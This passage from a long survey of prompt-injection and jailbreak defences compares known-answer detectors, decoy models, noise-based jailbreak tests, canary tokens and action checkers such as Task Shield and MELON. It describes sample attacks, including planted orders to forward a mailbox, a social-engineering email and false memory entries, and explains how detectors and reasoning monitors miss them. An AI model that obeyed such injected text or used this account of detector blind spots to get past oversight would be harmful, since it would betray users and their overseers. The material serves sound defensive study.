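The first part rewards the model for omitting the key from its output when the text is contaminated, and the second rewards it for including the key when the text is clean. The weight β sets the balance between the two. The attacker tries to get the key back into the output while making a second model, which stands in for the real assistant, perform the injected task. Without that second requirement, the attacker could succeed simply by removing the injection.

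Finding the exact solution would be extremely hard, so the software improves the attack for a while, trains the detector against the result, and repeats. Three rounds on 500 summarisation tasks were enough, and took about three hours on one graphics card, which cost 90 cents to rent.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven ordinary language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. Each served as both the real task and the injected one, which makes 49 combinations. They used nine published attacks to produce 35,700 contaminated texts, and also tested 700 clean ones. DataSentinel detected every contaminated text in most settings and never missed more than 7%. It raised one false alarm on the clean texts.

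The next table compares it with other detectors built on the same model, Mistral-7B. The miss rates are for NeuralExec, an optimised attack and the most effective of the nine. Each range covers the seven tasks.

| Detector | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly whether the text contains injected instructions | 89–100% | 8–100% |
| Model fine-tuned as a classifier | 10–98% | 20–55% |
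| The same, with training against a simulated attacker | 30–72% | 13–57% |
| Known-answer detection, no extra training | 1–10% | 0–21% |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Mistral-7B was useless at answering the question directly, but its behaviour on the key test was informative even before any training. The third row suggests that DataSentinel's success doesn't come from the game alone, since a classifier trained through a similar game still flagged at least 30% of clean texts. However, these classifiers are weak baselines. The ordinary fine-tuned one learned from 1,000 examples built from a single dataset, compared with 20,000 for PromptShield. A better general model also does far better when asked directly, as GPT-4.1 did in PromptArmor.

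DataSentinel also seems to work for assistants it wasn't trained with. Liu and colleagues trained it with a single model standing in for the assistant, then optimised attacks against four other models. DataSentinel missed at most 1% of those attacks. A company could therefore sell one detector to many developers.

The near-zero false positive rate needs more caution. One alarm in 700 texts is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.8%, which would mean some 8,000 false alarms on a service handling a million inputs a day. The clean texts were also mostly short prose. Liu warns that false positive rates on prose don't predict those on tool outputs, and that a change of format alone can change the rate.

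DataSentinel may also flag harmless instructions, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and emails are full of them. Its training rewards the model for leaving out the key when the text contains an instruction. If a colleague in case A writes "please send me the slides by Friday", an easily diverted model might start drafting a reply, and the software would hold back a harmless email. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the detector more context, such as the chat history. That might help, but it would make a very simple test more like a judgment about whose instructions count.

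The detector has the opposite problem with manipulations that contain no instruction, which it can miss. Liu and colleagues tested an attack that was designed with knowledge of the detector and rewrote the whole text. The injected task was sentiment analysis (labelling a text positive or negative). DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these attacks when the real task was different, but 87% when it was also sentiment analysis. When the tasks match, the attacker only needs to make the model reach the wrong answer, much as the false deadline does in case D. The detection model then has no instruction to follow, so it repeats the key.

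Choudhary and colleagues identify a weakness in the whole design. The test instruction and the untrusted text share one context, so the text can influence the test.

### Decoy models

Known-answer detection checks the detection model's output for one thing. A decoy model, sometimes called a canary, also reads the suspect text first, but the software looks for several signs that the text has taken over the decoy.

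Little-canary, the open-source tool from Hermes Labs, uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Hermes Labs chose a weak model for the reason that led Liu and colleagues to train one, that it will follow attacks which a stronger model might resist. The software checks the decoy's response for four signs:

- it has adopted a persona from the text;
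- it repeats or accepts an injected instruction as its own;
- it complies where it should have refused;
- it reveals instructions that it should have kept private.

The software turns off randomness in the decoy's choice of words, so the decoy always gives the same response to the same input. By default, the software uses regular expressions to recognise the four signs. Little-canary therefore still relies on pattern matching, but applies it to the decoy's response instead of the attacker's text. This is still a reasonable approach if hijacked models respond in fewer ways than attackers can write. Hermes Labs offers a second language model as an experimental replacement for the patterns.

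Hermes Labs reports that, on 208 attack prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 69.2% by itself and 98.6% with little-canary in front. Each check added about a quarter of a second. These are the developer's own figures, and they include the effect of other parts of the system besides the decoy. Hermes Labs' *Little Canary*, the package documentation, describes an ordinary pattern filter that reads the input before the decoy does. Doubtful inputs can also go on to the main model with a warning attached. On a separate set of 160 attacks, the filter and the decoy together blocked only 37%. Hermes Labs' *little-canary*, the project's code page, gives results for 400 attacks from TensorTrust, a public collection. The full system with Claude Opus stopped 396 of them, but the pattern filter alone had blocked 241. The decoy, the warnings and Claude's own resistance stopped the other 155, and the totals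 don't show how much each contributed.

Little-canary raised no false alarms on 40 realistic customer messages. A detector with a true false positive rate of 5% would do the same by chance about one time in eight, so an operator can't learn much from a test this small. Hermes Labs has no data from production use. It warns that the tool lets everything through unchecked if the decoy is unavailable, a design it chose so that a fault in the detector wouldn't bring down the whole application.

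Another tool, canary-scan, is closer to known-answer detection. As the developer explains on Pkg Stats' *canary-scan* page, it sends the text to a small, cheap model and tells the model to echo it exactly. The known answer is then the text itself, and any difference left after normalisation (the removal of trivial variations) raises an alarm. The model also has access to five fake tools, and trying to call one raises an alarm too. The fake tools are an attractive idea for protecting agents, because a call to one resembles the harm the defender fears. Exact copying may be harder to rely on. PromptArmor's developers found that models often change spacing and punctuation when they copy a passage, and a weak model could make mistakes copying a long, messy email that contains no attack.

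### Adding noise to a jailbreak

A test for jailbreaks can check whether the model still refuses requests it should refuse. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, do this by changing the prompt slightly and checking whether the model then refuses.

People and software typically produce jailbreaks by starting with a harmful request that the model refuses and revising it, over many attempts, until the model complies. Lin and colleagues infer that successful prompts are rare and surrounded by similar prompts that fail, so a small push in a suitable direction should make the model refuse again. The same push should not make the model refuse a harmless prompt, which has no refusals nearby.

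A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before processing it. Lin and colleagues push the model by adding noise to the embeddings of a few tokens, usually including the last one. Changing the last token's embedding had more effect than changing those of the words that seemed most harmful. Weak noise often did nothing, and very strong noise produced gibberish. Between the two, the strengths that brought back a refusal were scattered among others that made no difference, so no single strength was enough.

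The detector therefore searches for a refusal, first moving embeddings towards a handful of points that worked well in earlier trials on the same model, then trying random strengths. If any attempt produces a refusal, it labels the prompt a jailbreak. If it reaches its limit on attempts without a refusal, it labels the prompt harmless.

Lin and colleagues tried the noise test on three open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It detected 87% to 100% of successful jailbreaks for four of the five attack methods, and 52% to 68% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest. It flagged 0% to 2% of the prompts in two collections of ordinary instructions. On the Qwen model, Llama Guard 3 detected 18% of the AutoDAN-Turbo jailbreaks, compared with 52% for the noise test. GuardReasoner, a classifier that reasons before deciding, detected 65% but also flagged 24% of one collection of ordinary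 instructions and 38% of the other.

The lower figures for AutoDAN-Turbo give reason to doubt that every jailbreak is fragile. If an attacker finds a framing that the model readily accepts, the model may still accept it after a small disturbance. The false positive rates could also be higher on different traffic. Most general instructions are very different from anything a model would refuse, but a little noise might be enough to make it refuse a nurse's question about lethal doses.

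The method needs access to the model's embeddings, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders. Lin and colleagues worked around this by searching on an open model, converting the disturbed embeddings back into words and sending the altered prompts to the closed model. With one altered prompt per jailbreak, this detected 18% of AutoDAN-Turbo jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and 22% on Gemini 2.5. With many altered prompts per jailbreak, it detected 56% and 76%. Using more altered prompts presumably also gives a harmless prompt more chances to draw a refusal by accident.

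Harmless prompts also take the most computation to check, because the search stops early only when it finds a refusal. Lin and colleagues reached a detection rate of 90% with a budget of 50 attempts, and almost every innocent user's prompt would need all 50. The test does little against the injection in case C, because an email assistant has no general reason to refuse to forward email. That request is wrong because of who made it, and adding noise to the request doesn't reveal that.

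### Secret markers

In this field, "canary" can also mean a canary token, which is easily confused with a decoy model. A canary token is a random string that a developer places in the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model. If the string appears in the model's output, some of those instructions have leaked. Klu (2026), a software vendor, points out that this works whatever method the attacker used, and that it almost never raises false alarms because nobody would write such a string by chance.

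A marker and a known-answer test both use a random string. The known-answer test raises an alarm when the string is missing, because the model should have repeated it, while the marker raises one when the string appears, because the model should have kept it private. A marker can therefore detect a leak of the text around it, but not other kinds of disobedience. In case C, for example, the assistant could forward every message in the mailbox without the marker appearing anywhere.

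## Checking an agent's actions against the user's request

To leak the mailbox in case C, the assistant has to call the tool that sends email. The application runs that tool, so software can compare the call with the user's request before letting it through. Unlike known-answer detection or a decoy model, this action check examines what the assistant itself is about to do.

### The check as an algorithm

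Let u be the user's request, h the history of the agent's actions so far, and a the tool call that the agent now proposes. The check is a loop:

1. The agent proposes a, and the software holds it.
2. A checker, usually another language model, receives u, h and a.
3. The checker decides whether a serves u, given h.
4. If it does, the software runs a and adds it to h. If it doesn't, the software blocks a, then either ends the task or tells the agent to replan.
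5. The loop repeats until the agent proposes no more calls.

In the email example, the assistant first proposes to fetch today's mail, which is clearly needed for the request, so the call runs. In case C, it then proposes to forward the mailbox, which doesn't help produce a summary, so the call fails the check. In case B, the assistant never proposes to send anything, and the user gets the summary without interruption.

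The check has to evaluate each call separately. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines one function that tests whether a whole sequence of actions serves the user's objective and another that evaluates a single action. It notes that an agent can pass the first and fail the second. The assistant in case C might do this if it also delivers a good summary.

Developers disagree about what should happen after a failed check. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) ends the run. OpenAI's check, according to the *Quickstart* for its guardrails software, rejects the call by default but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. Letting the agent continue saves the summary in case C, but it also gives a manipulated agent another try. If the checker itself breaks down, the first guard blocks the call, while OpenAI's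 lets it through by default.

### Auditing the run for a change of goal

The most direct way to build a checker is to show a language model what the agent has been doing and ask whether the agent has strayed from the user's goal. Meta's AlignmentCheck, one of the LlamaFirewall guardrails, does this by giving a model a few worked examples and having it compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated objective. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe the tool as still experimental.

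The model's output has three parts: an observation of what the agent did, a thought about whether that fits the objective, and a conclusion of true or false. Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial* shows the output for an agent that booked an appointment and sent a confirmation, as the user had asked, then tried to attach a malicious file to the email. In that output, the earlier steps were judged to fit the request and the attachment was not. The conclusion was "true", and the software flagged the case for a human decision.

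AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning, so it can raise an alarm before the agent proposes a harmful call. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel agent that reads a poisoned review page. The page contains instructions to summarise the user's chat history and send the summary to an outside address. AlignmentCheck should detect the agent's shift from the itinerary to the chat history and stop the agent before it prepares the web request that would send the summary.

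OpenAI's guardrail for tool calls asks a model a similar question about one step at a time. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent proposes both a weather lookup and a bank transfer. The model returns its confidence, from 0 to 1, that an action is out of line with the request, and the guardrail triggers above a threshold such as 0.7. It is designed to allow clumsy but reasonable actions. The guardrail also checks what a tool returns, and would flag a weather report that included the user's bank balance.

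OpenAI's published detection rates depend heavily on the test. An earlier version of *Prompt Injection Detection* used 1,000 synthetic examples, half of them misaligned. At a 1% false positive rate, the default model, GPT-4.1-mini, detected 98.6% of the misaligned examples, and GPT-5 detected 99.8%. The later version uses AgentDojo runs and further synthetic attacks. At the same false positive rate, GPT-5 detected 58% and the default model detected none.

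The zero detection rate makes the method look worse than it is, because the later test has only 97 harmless runs. A single false alarm exceeds the 1% limit, so the threshold has to be higher than the score of every harmless run. At a looser threshold, the default model caught 95% of attacks, and its reported precision implies about two false alarms, a false positive rate of about 2%. Even at that rate, only about 4% of alarms would be real on a service where one run in a thousand contained an attack. The guardrail also makes two checks for every tool call, and each takes the default model about a second and a half.

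### Tracing each instruction to the user

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) propose requiring every instruction and tool call in a conversation to contribute to something the user asked for, whether or not it looks harmful. In one of their examples, a menu contains a planted line telling assistants to give preparation steps and costs for every dish. Obeying it would do little damage, but the user wanted only the steps for spaghetti carbonara.

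Task Shield uses a language model to extract instructions from each message, including implied ones. Those from the user become a list of tasks, t₁, t₂ and so on. For any instruction or call e from elsewhere, the model gives a score c(e, tⱼ) between 0 and 1 for how much e contributes to each task, and the software adds up the scores:

C(e) = Σⱼ c(e, tⱼ).

If the total is zero, or below a very small threshold, Task Shield flags e. The rule is lenient towards intermediate steps. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high, even though it doesn't book one. If the user wants to share a budget, searching recent files for it gets a medium score, because the search might not find it.

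In the email example, the list has two tasks, summarising the messages and listing the deadlines. The planted instruction to forward the mailbox scores zero on both. Task Shield flags it when the email arrives and, if the assistant obeys anyway, flags the call too. Like an input classifier, it therefore raises an alarm in both case B and case C. But it checks instructions against this user's request rather than a general idea of malice, so it should let the same sentence pass if the user had asked for the mailbox to go to that address. After an alarm, Task Shield gives the assistant the email with a warning and a reminder of the user's tasks, and the assistant continues working.

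Jia, Qin and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and checker. Under the strongest of three attacks, it cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent completed 70% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 50% without a defence. The attack success rate was highest for the banking agent, at 6.3%, perhaps because a planted payment looks much like one the user wanted. The researchers ran each task once, used only OpenAI's models, and acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the checker could do better. Such an attacker could target the checker through the untrusted text it reads to extract instructions.

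A check on contribution also has to examine a call's arguments. In another of their examples, a user asks the assistant to email Alice, and it chooses the right tool but emails Bob. ProvenanceGuard, the system in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), splits the check into stages for this reason. It first evaluates whether the current step justifies the choice of tool, then whether the context supports the values in the call, and finally whether the user's words support the agent's interpretation of a vague request.

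### Running the agent again without the request

In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) detect hijacked agents without asking a model for a verdict. They reason that a legitimate action depends on the user's request, whereas a hijacked one depends mainly on the injected text, so a hijacked agent should propose much the same tool call without that request.

MELON tests this by running the agent twice. The original run is the ordinary one. In the masked run, the software replaces the user's request with a neutral task, which is to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it. The agent gets the same tool outputs in both runs. The software stores every call that the masked run proposes in a cache, H. It then turns each call into an embedding, φ, and raises an alarm if any call c in the original run is close enough to any call m in the cache:

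alarm if cos(φ(c), φ(m)) > θ for some m in H, with θ = 0.8.

The cosine, a standard measure of similarity, equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way. The table below shows how the rule would work on the email example once the assistant has fetched the day's messages. The second row adds a colleague's harmless request to the ordinary inbox.

| Emails | Masked run proposes | Original run proposes | Alarm |
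|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Case A, with a colleague asking for some slides | An email to the colleague | Nothing | No |
| Case B | An email to the stranger | Nothing | No |
| Case C | An email to the stranger | An email to the stranger | Yes |

MELON separates cases B and C, which known-answer detection cannot do. The colleague's request affects MELON's result only if the assistant acts on it in the original run.

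In the original run, the agent may finish the user's task before starting the injected one, while in the masked run it starts the injected task immediately, so the software needs the cache to match calls from different steps. The software ignores the agent's prose and some of the calls' arguments. For an email it compares only the recipients, because two versions of the same theft may have different subject lines. When Zhu and colleagues compared the agent's full responses instead, the strongest attack succeeded 17.3% of the time, up from 0.95%.

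MELON was tested on AgentDojo with three models. On GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%, averaged over four attacks, but the agent also completed fewer of the users' tasks. Without an attack, completion fell from 80% to 68%. Under the strongest attack, it fell from 54% to 33%, whereas Task Shield had raised it in a similar test on the same model. Much of that difference probably arises because MELON stops the whole task after an alarm, while Task Shield lets the agent continue. Adding a reminder of the user's request to MELON brought completion under the strongest attack back to 52%, with 1.3% of attacks succeeding.

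MELON's false positive rate was 9.3%, or nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to act on instructions in outside content. For example, one user asked it to pay a bill that contained instructions to transfer money to a certain account. The masked run proposes the payment because of the bill, and the original run proposes the same payment because of the user's request, so MELON raises an alarm. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, because the agent would be acting on instructions nobody had verified. They are partly right, since a forged bill would look the same. But the user did ask the agent to pay the bill, and a bank whose customers use an agent to pay bills could hardly accept a detector that blocks those payments.

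The comparison also misses attacks that need no tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that evaded it, and 73% worked through the agent's written answer, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. In another 15%, the agent already had some of the information needed for the attacker's task. It looked this information up again only in the masked run, so the tool calls in the two runs didn't match.

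MELON calls the agent's model a second time at every step, which roughly doubles the cost of running an agent through a company's interface. The two runs can go in parallel, which keeps the added delay small. Zhu and colleagues also give a guarantee for a version with n masked runs, each with a different neutral task. If harmless actions have an average similarity of μ and the threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most e^(−2n(θ − μ)²). With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 masked runs, that is about 0.0003. The bound assumes that errors in the runs are independent, which seems unlikely. If a payment matches because it is requested in the bill, it could well match under most of the neutral tasks.

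Later methods also try to identify what caused a call. *CausalArmor* (2026) checks only privileged calls, such as those that write, send or execute something, and not reading or searching. *AttriGuard* (2026) counts a call as driven by untrusted content only if that content influenced it beyond what the user's task warrants. Under this definition, a bill may supply the account number for a payment the user requested. However, a person or model must then decide what the task warrants, which MELON's comparison did not require.

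### What the checker may read

A checker needs the proposed call and, except in MELON, the user's request. It is less clear whether the checker should also read the agent's reasoning and the content the agent read.

Tool outputs show why an agent is doing something, but an attacker may have written them. The injected email might claim, for example, that the user has agreed to send the mailbox to an auditor. If that claim fools the assistant, it may also fool a checker that reads the same email. Google (2026) tells developers of browser agents that a checker typically works without exposure to untrusted content, and says that Chrome's own checker receives only metadata about the proposed action. Keeping untrusted content from the checker gives incomplete protection if the checker still reads a call's full arguments, which can contain text the attacker wrote.

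A protected checker can't tell where a value came from. If the user asks the assistant to reply to Maria and confirm Thursday, the checker can verify that sending one email is reasonable, but not that the address is correct. The address might come from Maria's message or from a line somebody planted in another email, or the assistant might have made it up.

Some designs give the checker information about where values came from without giving it whole documents. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), the checker receives the request, the call, a few earlier calls, a label for the source of each argument, and short excerpts of the relevant untrusted text, marked as data. It then judges whether a value came from the kind of content where one would expect to find it or from a passage giving orders. For example, it would accept an address from the sender line of Maria's email but reject one from a sentence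 telling assistants where to send replies. The excerpts still contain some of the attacker's words, though far fewer than a full inbox would.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) uses a planning model to specify where each security-critical value may come from. For example, the plan can require a value to appear word for word in the user's request or in the output of a named tool. For the bill, the plan could allow an account number only from the bill's own file. This would allow the payment that MELON blocked but still stop an account number from an unrelated email. It wouldn't help if the attacker had altered the bill.

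A manipulated agent can also produce a persuasive justification for a harmful call, so Claude Code's checker reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in the comparison behind this choice, adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs made the checker worse at catching dangerous actions. A checker that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. ProvenanceGuard hides even the proposed action from the model that decides how to interpret a vague request, so that the model can't simply accept what the agent has chosen.

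An agent's reasoning can also omit the harmful action it is about to take. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran agents many times from the point where they had read an injection. In one banking case, the injected instruction was to change the password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had looked for last month's bill and wondered whether the user's message was a test, but had not mentioned passwords. It then changed the password, as it did in all four reruns from that halfway point. Six monitors that read the reasoning all rated the danger near zero, although the researchers had told them what the injected instruction was.

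Strong models did much better when they judged the calls that the agents made. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 separated planted calls from requested ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, even though they had read the tool output containing the injection and had not been told which instruction was planted. But these attacks targeted the agent, not the judge. GPT-4o, in the same role, could not distinguish planted calls from requested ones. Task Shield got good results with GPT-4o, perhaps because it has the model answer a narrower question about each instruction and also warns the agent.

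Jia, Liu and colleagues point out that judging an agent's tool calls once they are written gives no advance warning, while monitoring its reasoning sometimes can. Advance warning matters less for an action check, because the check holds each call until it has been judged. It would still save some computation, and could let software remind the agent of its task before the agent chooses an action.

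### Related, necessary or authorised

Each of these checkers needs a standard for when an action serves a request, and developers use at least three. An action is *related* to the request if it could help achieve the goal. It is *necessary* if the agent can't finish the task without it. It is *authorised* if the user's or developer's instructions permit it, explicitly or by reasonable implication.

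Suppose one of the emails the assistant has to summarise mentions "the deadline we agreed by phone", and nobody has written the date down anywhere.

| Proposed call | Related | Necessary | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch today's emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open an attachment to an email that already states its deadline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Write to the sender to ask for the missing date | Yes | Yes | No |
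| Add the deadlines to a shared team calendar | Yes | No | No |
| Forward the mailbox to a stranger | No | No | No |

Writing to the sender to ask for the missing date is harder to judge. The list will be incomplete without the date, but the user asked for a summary and may not want the assistant writing to other people in their name. A sensible assistant would leave the date blank and tell the user it is missing.

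OpenAI's guardrail allows related actions that help with the goal, which is close to the related standard. The checker in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), which guards against tools with poisoned descriptions, is more lenient. It accepts a tool that might gather information for a later step, and it is instructed to reject only tools completely unrelated to the task. Standards like these cause few false alarms. They would flag the forwarded mailbox and allow the other four calls in the table.

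An attacker can make a harmful action look related to the user's request. In one of Meta's examples, the agent reads in a travel site's response that it can plan the holiday better if it first sends the customer's passport scans to an outside address. An attacker can also make an action necessary, by putting a deadline the agent needs on a website that shows it only to visitors who upload their mailbox. Untrusted content can change the facts that determine whether an action is related or necessary, but it can't by itself give the user's permission. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* illustrates the distinction with a cooking assistant that could record sound in the kitchen. A request for recipes doesn't authorise the recording, even though it might reveal useful ingredients.

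Authorisation is therefore the standard that fits the order of authority in the Model Spec. It is also the hardest to apply, because users do not state most of what they permit and can authorise an agent to follow instructions in a document. Jia, Qin and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an assistant to complete a to-do list. The list includes paying the electricity bill and buying groceries, which the user has authorised without mentioning either. If the list is a shared page and a stranger adds a line about forwarding the mailbox, that line is related to the request and the agent needs to act on it to complete the list. To reject the line, a checker would have to identify who wrote it or infer that the user would never have agreed to it.

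## Can malice be recognised from the text?

An action check can at least compare a stranger's line on a shared to-do list with the user's request. An ordinary input classifier has only the list. This suggests an argument against classifying inputs:

1. Whether an instruction is malicious depends on the model's task and on who has authority over the model.
2. A classifier that reads only the text has neither piece of information.
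3. It must therefore rely on features that merely accompany attacks, such as certain words or formats.

If the argument is right, more training data won't solve the problem, because the missing information isn't in the text.

### The same words in different places

Jia and colleagues, who developed the detector AlignSentinel, give the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar tool. The tool returns advice such as "simplify complex sentences". This instruction appears in untrusted content, but the assistant should follow it because it is an *aligned instruction*, one that serves the intended task. If the user instead asks for a faithful translation of a style guide that contains the same advice, an assistant that obeyed it would spoil the translation. A classifier given only those words must label them the same way in both cases, so the first premise seems correct.

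A command's authority can also change with its source. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) pairs two nearly identical commands, one typed by the user and the other quoted from a web page that the user wants summarised. The model should obey only the command the user typed.

Aligned instructions are also common. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agents, points out that most instructions in third-party content are harmless and useful, like a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Earlier benchmarks rarely included such instructions, so a detector that flagged every instruction could do well on them and still stop a shopping agent at checkout.

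A security newsletter may quote an attack to warn its readers. A person could recognise the warning from the quotation marks and the surrounding article, without knowing the assistant's task, but classifiers often can't. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested two of them on 2,386 harmless security documents, many of which quoted or discussed attacks. A simple word-based classifier flagged 51.9% of the documents, and the smaller version of PromptGuard 2 flagged 21.3%.

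Phrase lists also flag harmless text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched a month of discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After the researchers removed text from AI review tools and repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of them were false alarms. Of the false alarms, 53 were ordinary English that happened to match, and 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks.

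The newsletter is weaker evidence for the argument than the grammar tool, because a better classifier could label it correctly from the same text. But it would be unsafe for a classifier to pass everything in quotation marks, since an attacker can use them too.

The second premise also has exceptions. A developer can restrict a classifier to tool outputs, which have no authority by default, and this placement supplies part of the missing information. If the application has a single task, training can supply the rest. For example, a classifier for a company that screens CVs could learn that honest CVs don't contain instructions to the screener. The premise applies best to a general-purpose detector that checks inputs to an assistant whose task changes with every request.

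### What classifiers learn instead

The third premise makes a prediction that researchers can test. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put it formally. Let z be the label on a training example x, and let φ(x) be some surface feature, such as the presence of a word. Training can succeed without learning anything about intent when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent of x; z),

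where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. If most attacks in the training data contain "ignore" and few harmless texts do, a classifier can get a good score by looking for "ignore".

Li and colleagues looked for three such shortcuts. *Position bias* means rejecting harmless text because it comes late in a prompt, and *token trigger bias* means rejecting it because it contains a word common in attacks. *Topic generalization bias* means doing worse on subjects that the training data didn't cover.

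Only the trigger test included input classifiers. It used 113 harmless prompts from NotInject, a collection that PIGuard's developers built to provoke false alarms. Each prompt contains three trigger words, which are common in attacks. The researchers measured how often five detectors flagged these prompts with and without the trigger words. They also tested the detectors on a separate set of ordinary harmless prompts.

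| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts flagged after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper reports that a single trigger word raises false alarms by up to 50 percentage points. That figure compares the first two columns for Lakera Guard, but those columns contain different prompts, and each prompt in the second has three trigger words. In the fairer comparison between the last two columns, removing the trigger words cut false alarms by 30 points for ProtectAI and by 1 to 11 points for the others. Trigger words account for most of PromptGuard 2's false alarms on this set, but Lakera Guard still flagged nearly half the prompts without them, so it must have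 been responding to something else.

The position test examined models trained to resist injections. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted how often a model gave no usable answer to each. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a Mistral model trained with a method called SecAlign failed to answer 1% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without that training, the rates were 3% and 2%. The Llama results are similar but are weaker evidence, because the prompt put the second question in the data slot, where these defences train a model not to follow instructions.

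The evidence for the topic bias is even weaker. The defended models scored lower on three exam benchmarks, but three of the four reported averages match those from the two-question test, so the drop could come from position instead of topic.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested more directly what detectors respond to, by varying whether an instruction had harmful wording and whether it stood alone or inside a document. ProtectAI's detector and both versions of PromptGuard 2 responded to harmful wording but not to whether the instruction was inside a document. This is a serious weakness for detecting indirect injection, because an instruction's location is one of the few clues to whether its author had the authority to give it.

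### Holding out a whole dataset

A classifier can also learn to recognise where its training examples came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin assembled 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts, such as emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier could label every Enron email correctly by learning what Enron emails look like, without learning anything about attacks.

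Ordinary tests don't reveal this, because they train and test on different texts from the same datasets. Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn, trained linear probes on a language model's activations for the other datasets, and tested them on the one held out. For Llama 3.1, AUROC fell from 0.996 on the ordinary test to 0.912 with whole datasets held out, which means the chance that a random harmless text scores above a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

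The probe flagged 0.8% of the Enron test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17% when it included none. The two tests used different samples of emails, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A company that installed this detector on its email assistant would be in the second situation, because the detector wouldn't have been trained on the company's own mail.

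The cause of the drop is less certain, because a new dataset may contain unfamiliar kinds of attack as well as an unfamiliar format. Fomin found 14 features that seemed to be shortcuts, but removing them changed AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close it. The drops may differ in size for text classifiers such as PIGuard, but PIGuard's collapse on AgentDojo suggests that these classifiers have a similar problem.

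This study supports the claim that classifiers learn shortcuts, but it doesn't show that missing context is the reason. In two of the datasets, BIPIA and InjecAgent, each prompt included the intended task as well as the suspect text. The probe on Llama 3.1 labelled 99% of InjecAgent correctly when it was held out, but only 63% of BIPIA. The same method on a small Qwen model detected none of InjecAgent's attacks. Evidently, a classifier may not use the task even when the prompt includes it.

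### Detecting a lie

Some attacks have few of the surface features that classifiers learn. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on people. It reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, with a list of action items. The list includes a request for the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to what the email calls a compliance system. The email also says the assistant has full authorisation to do this.

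In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about the new employee process. OpenAI says that classifiers that sort inputs into malicious and ordinary ones don't usually catch such developed attacks, though it gives no detection rates. It argues that detecting these attacks becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often "without necessary context". Its answer is to limit the damage a manipulated agent can do.

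This email does contain a clue, because it mentions what the software has permission to do. Colleagues rarely tell each other that, and a capable model might well flag it as suspicious. A better-written version could leave that sentence out. The model would then have to know whether the company has such a compliance system and whether the meeting took place. Knowing the user's task wouldn't settle either question, since the user asked the assistant to check every relevant source and the email offers one.

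Other email attacks look just as ordinary. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) examined a sample of its detector's errors in predicting which attacks would fully succeed. Missed attacks made up 44% of these errors, and many resembled normal meeting confirmations. On NotInject, the detector's largest groups of false alarms were harmless technical instructions and discussions of security or platforms.

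*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a purer case of lying, in which an attacker plants false statements in an agent's long-term memory. One gives the wrong number of Spotify playlists the user has. It contains no instruction and differs from a true memory only in the number, so its wording can't reveal that it is false. The false deadline in case D works the same way. OpenAI's comparison is exact for attacks like these, but less so for an instruction to forward the mailbox, which a detector could identify as out of place if it knew what the user had asked for.

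### Giving the classifier the task

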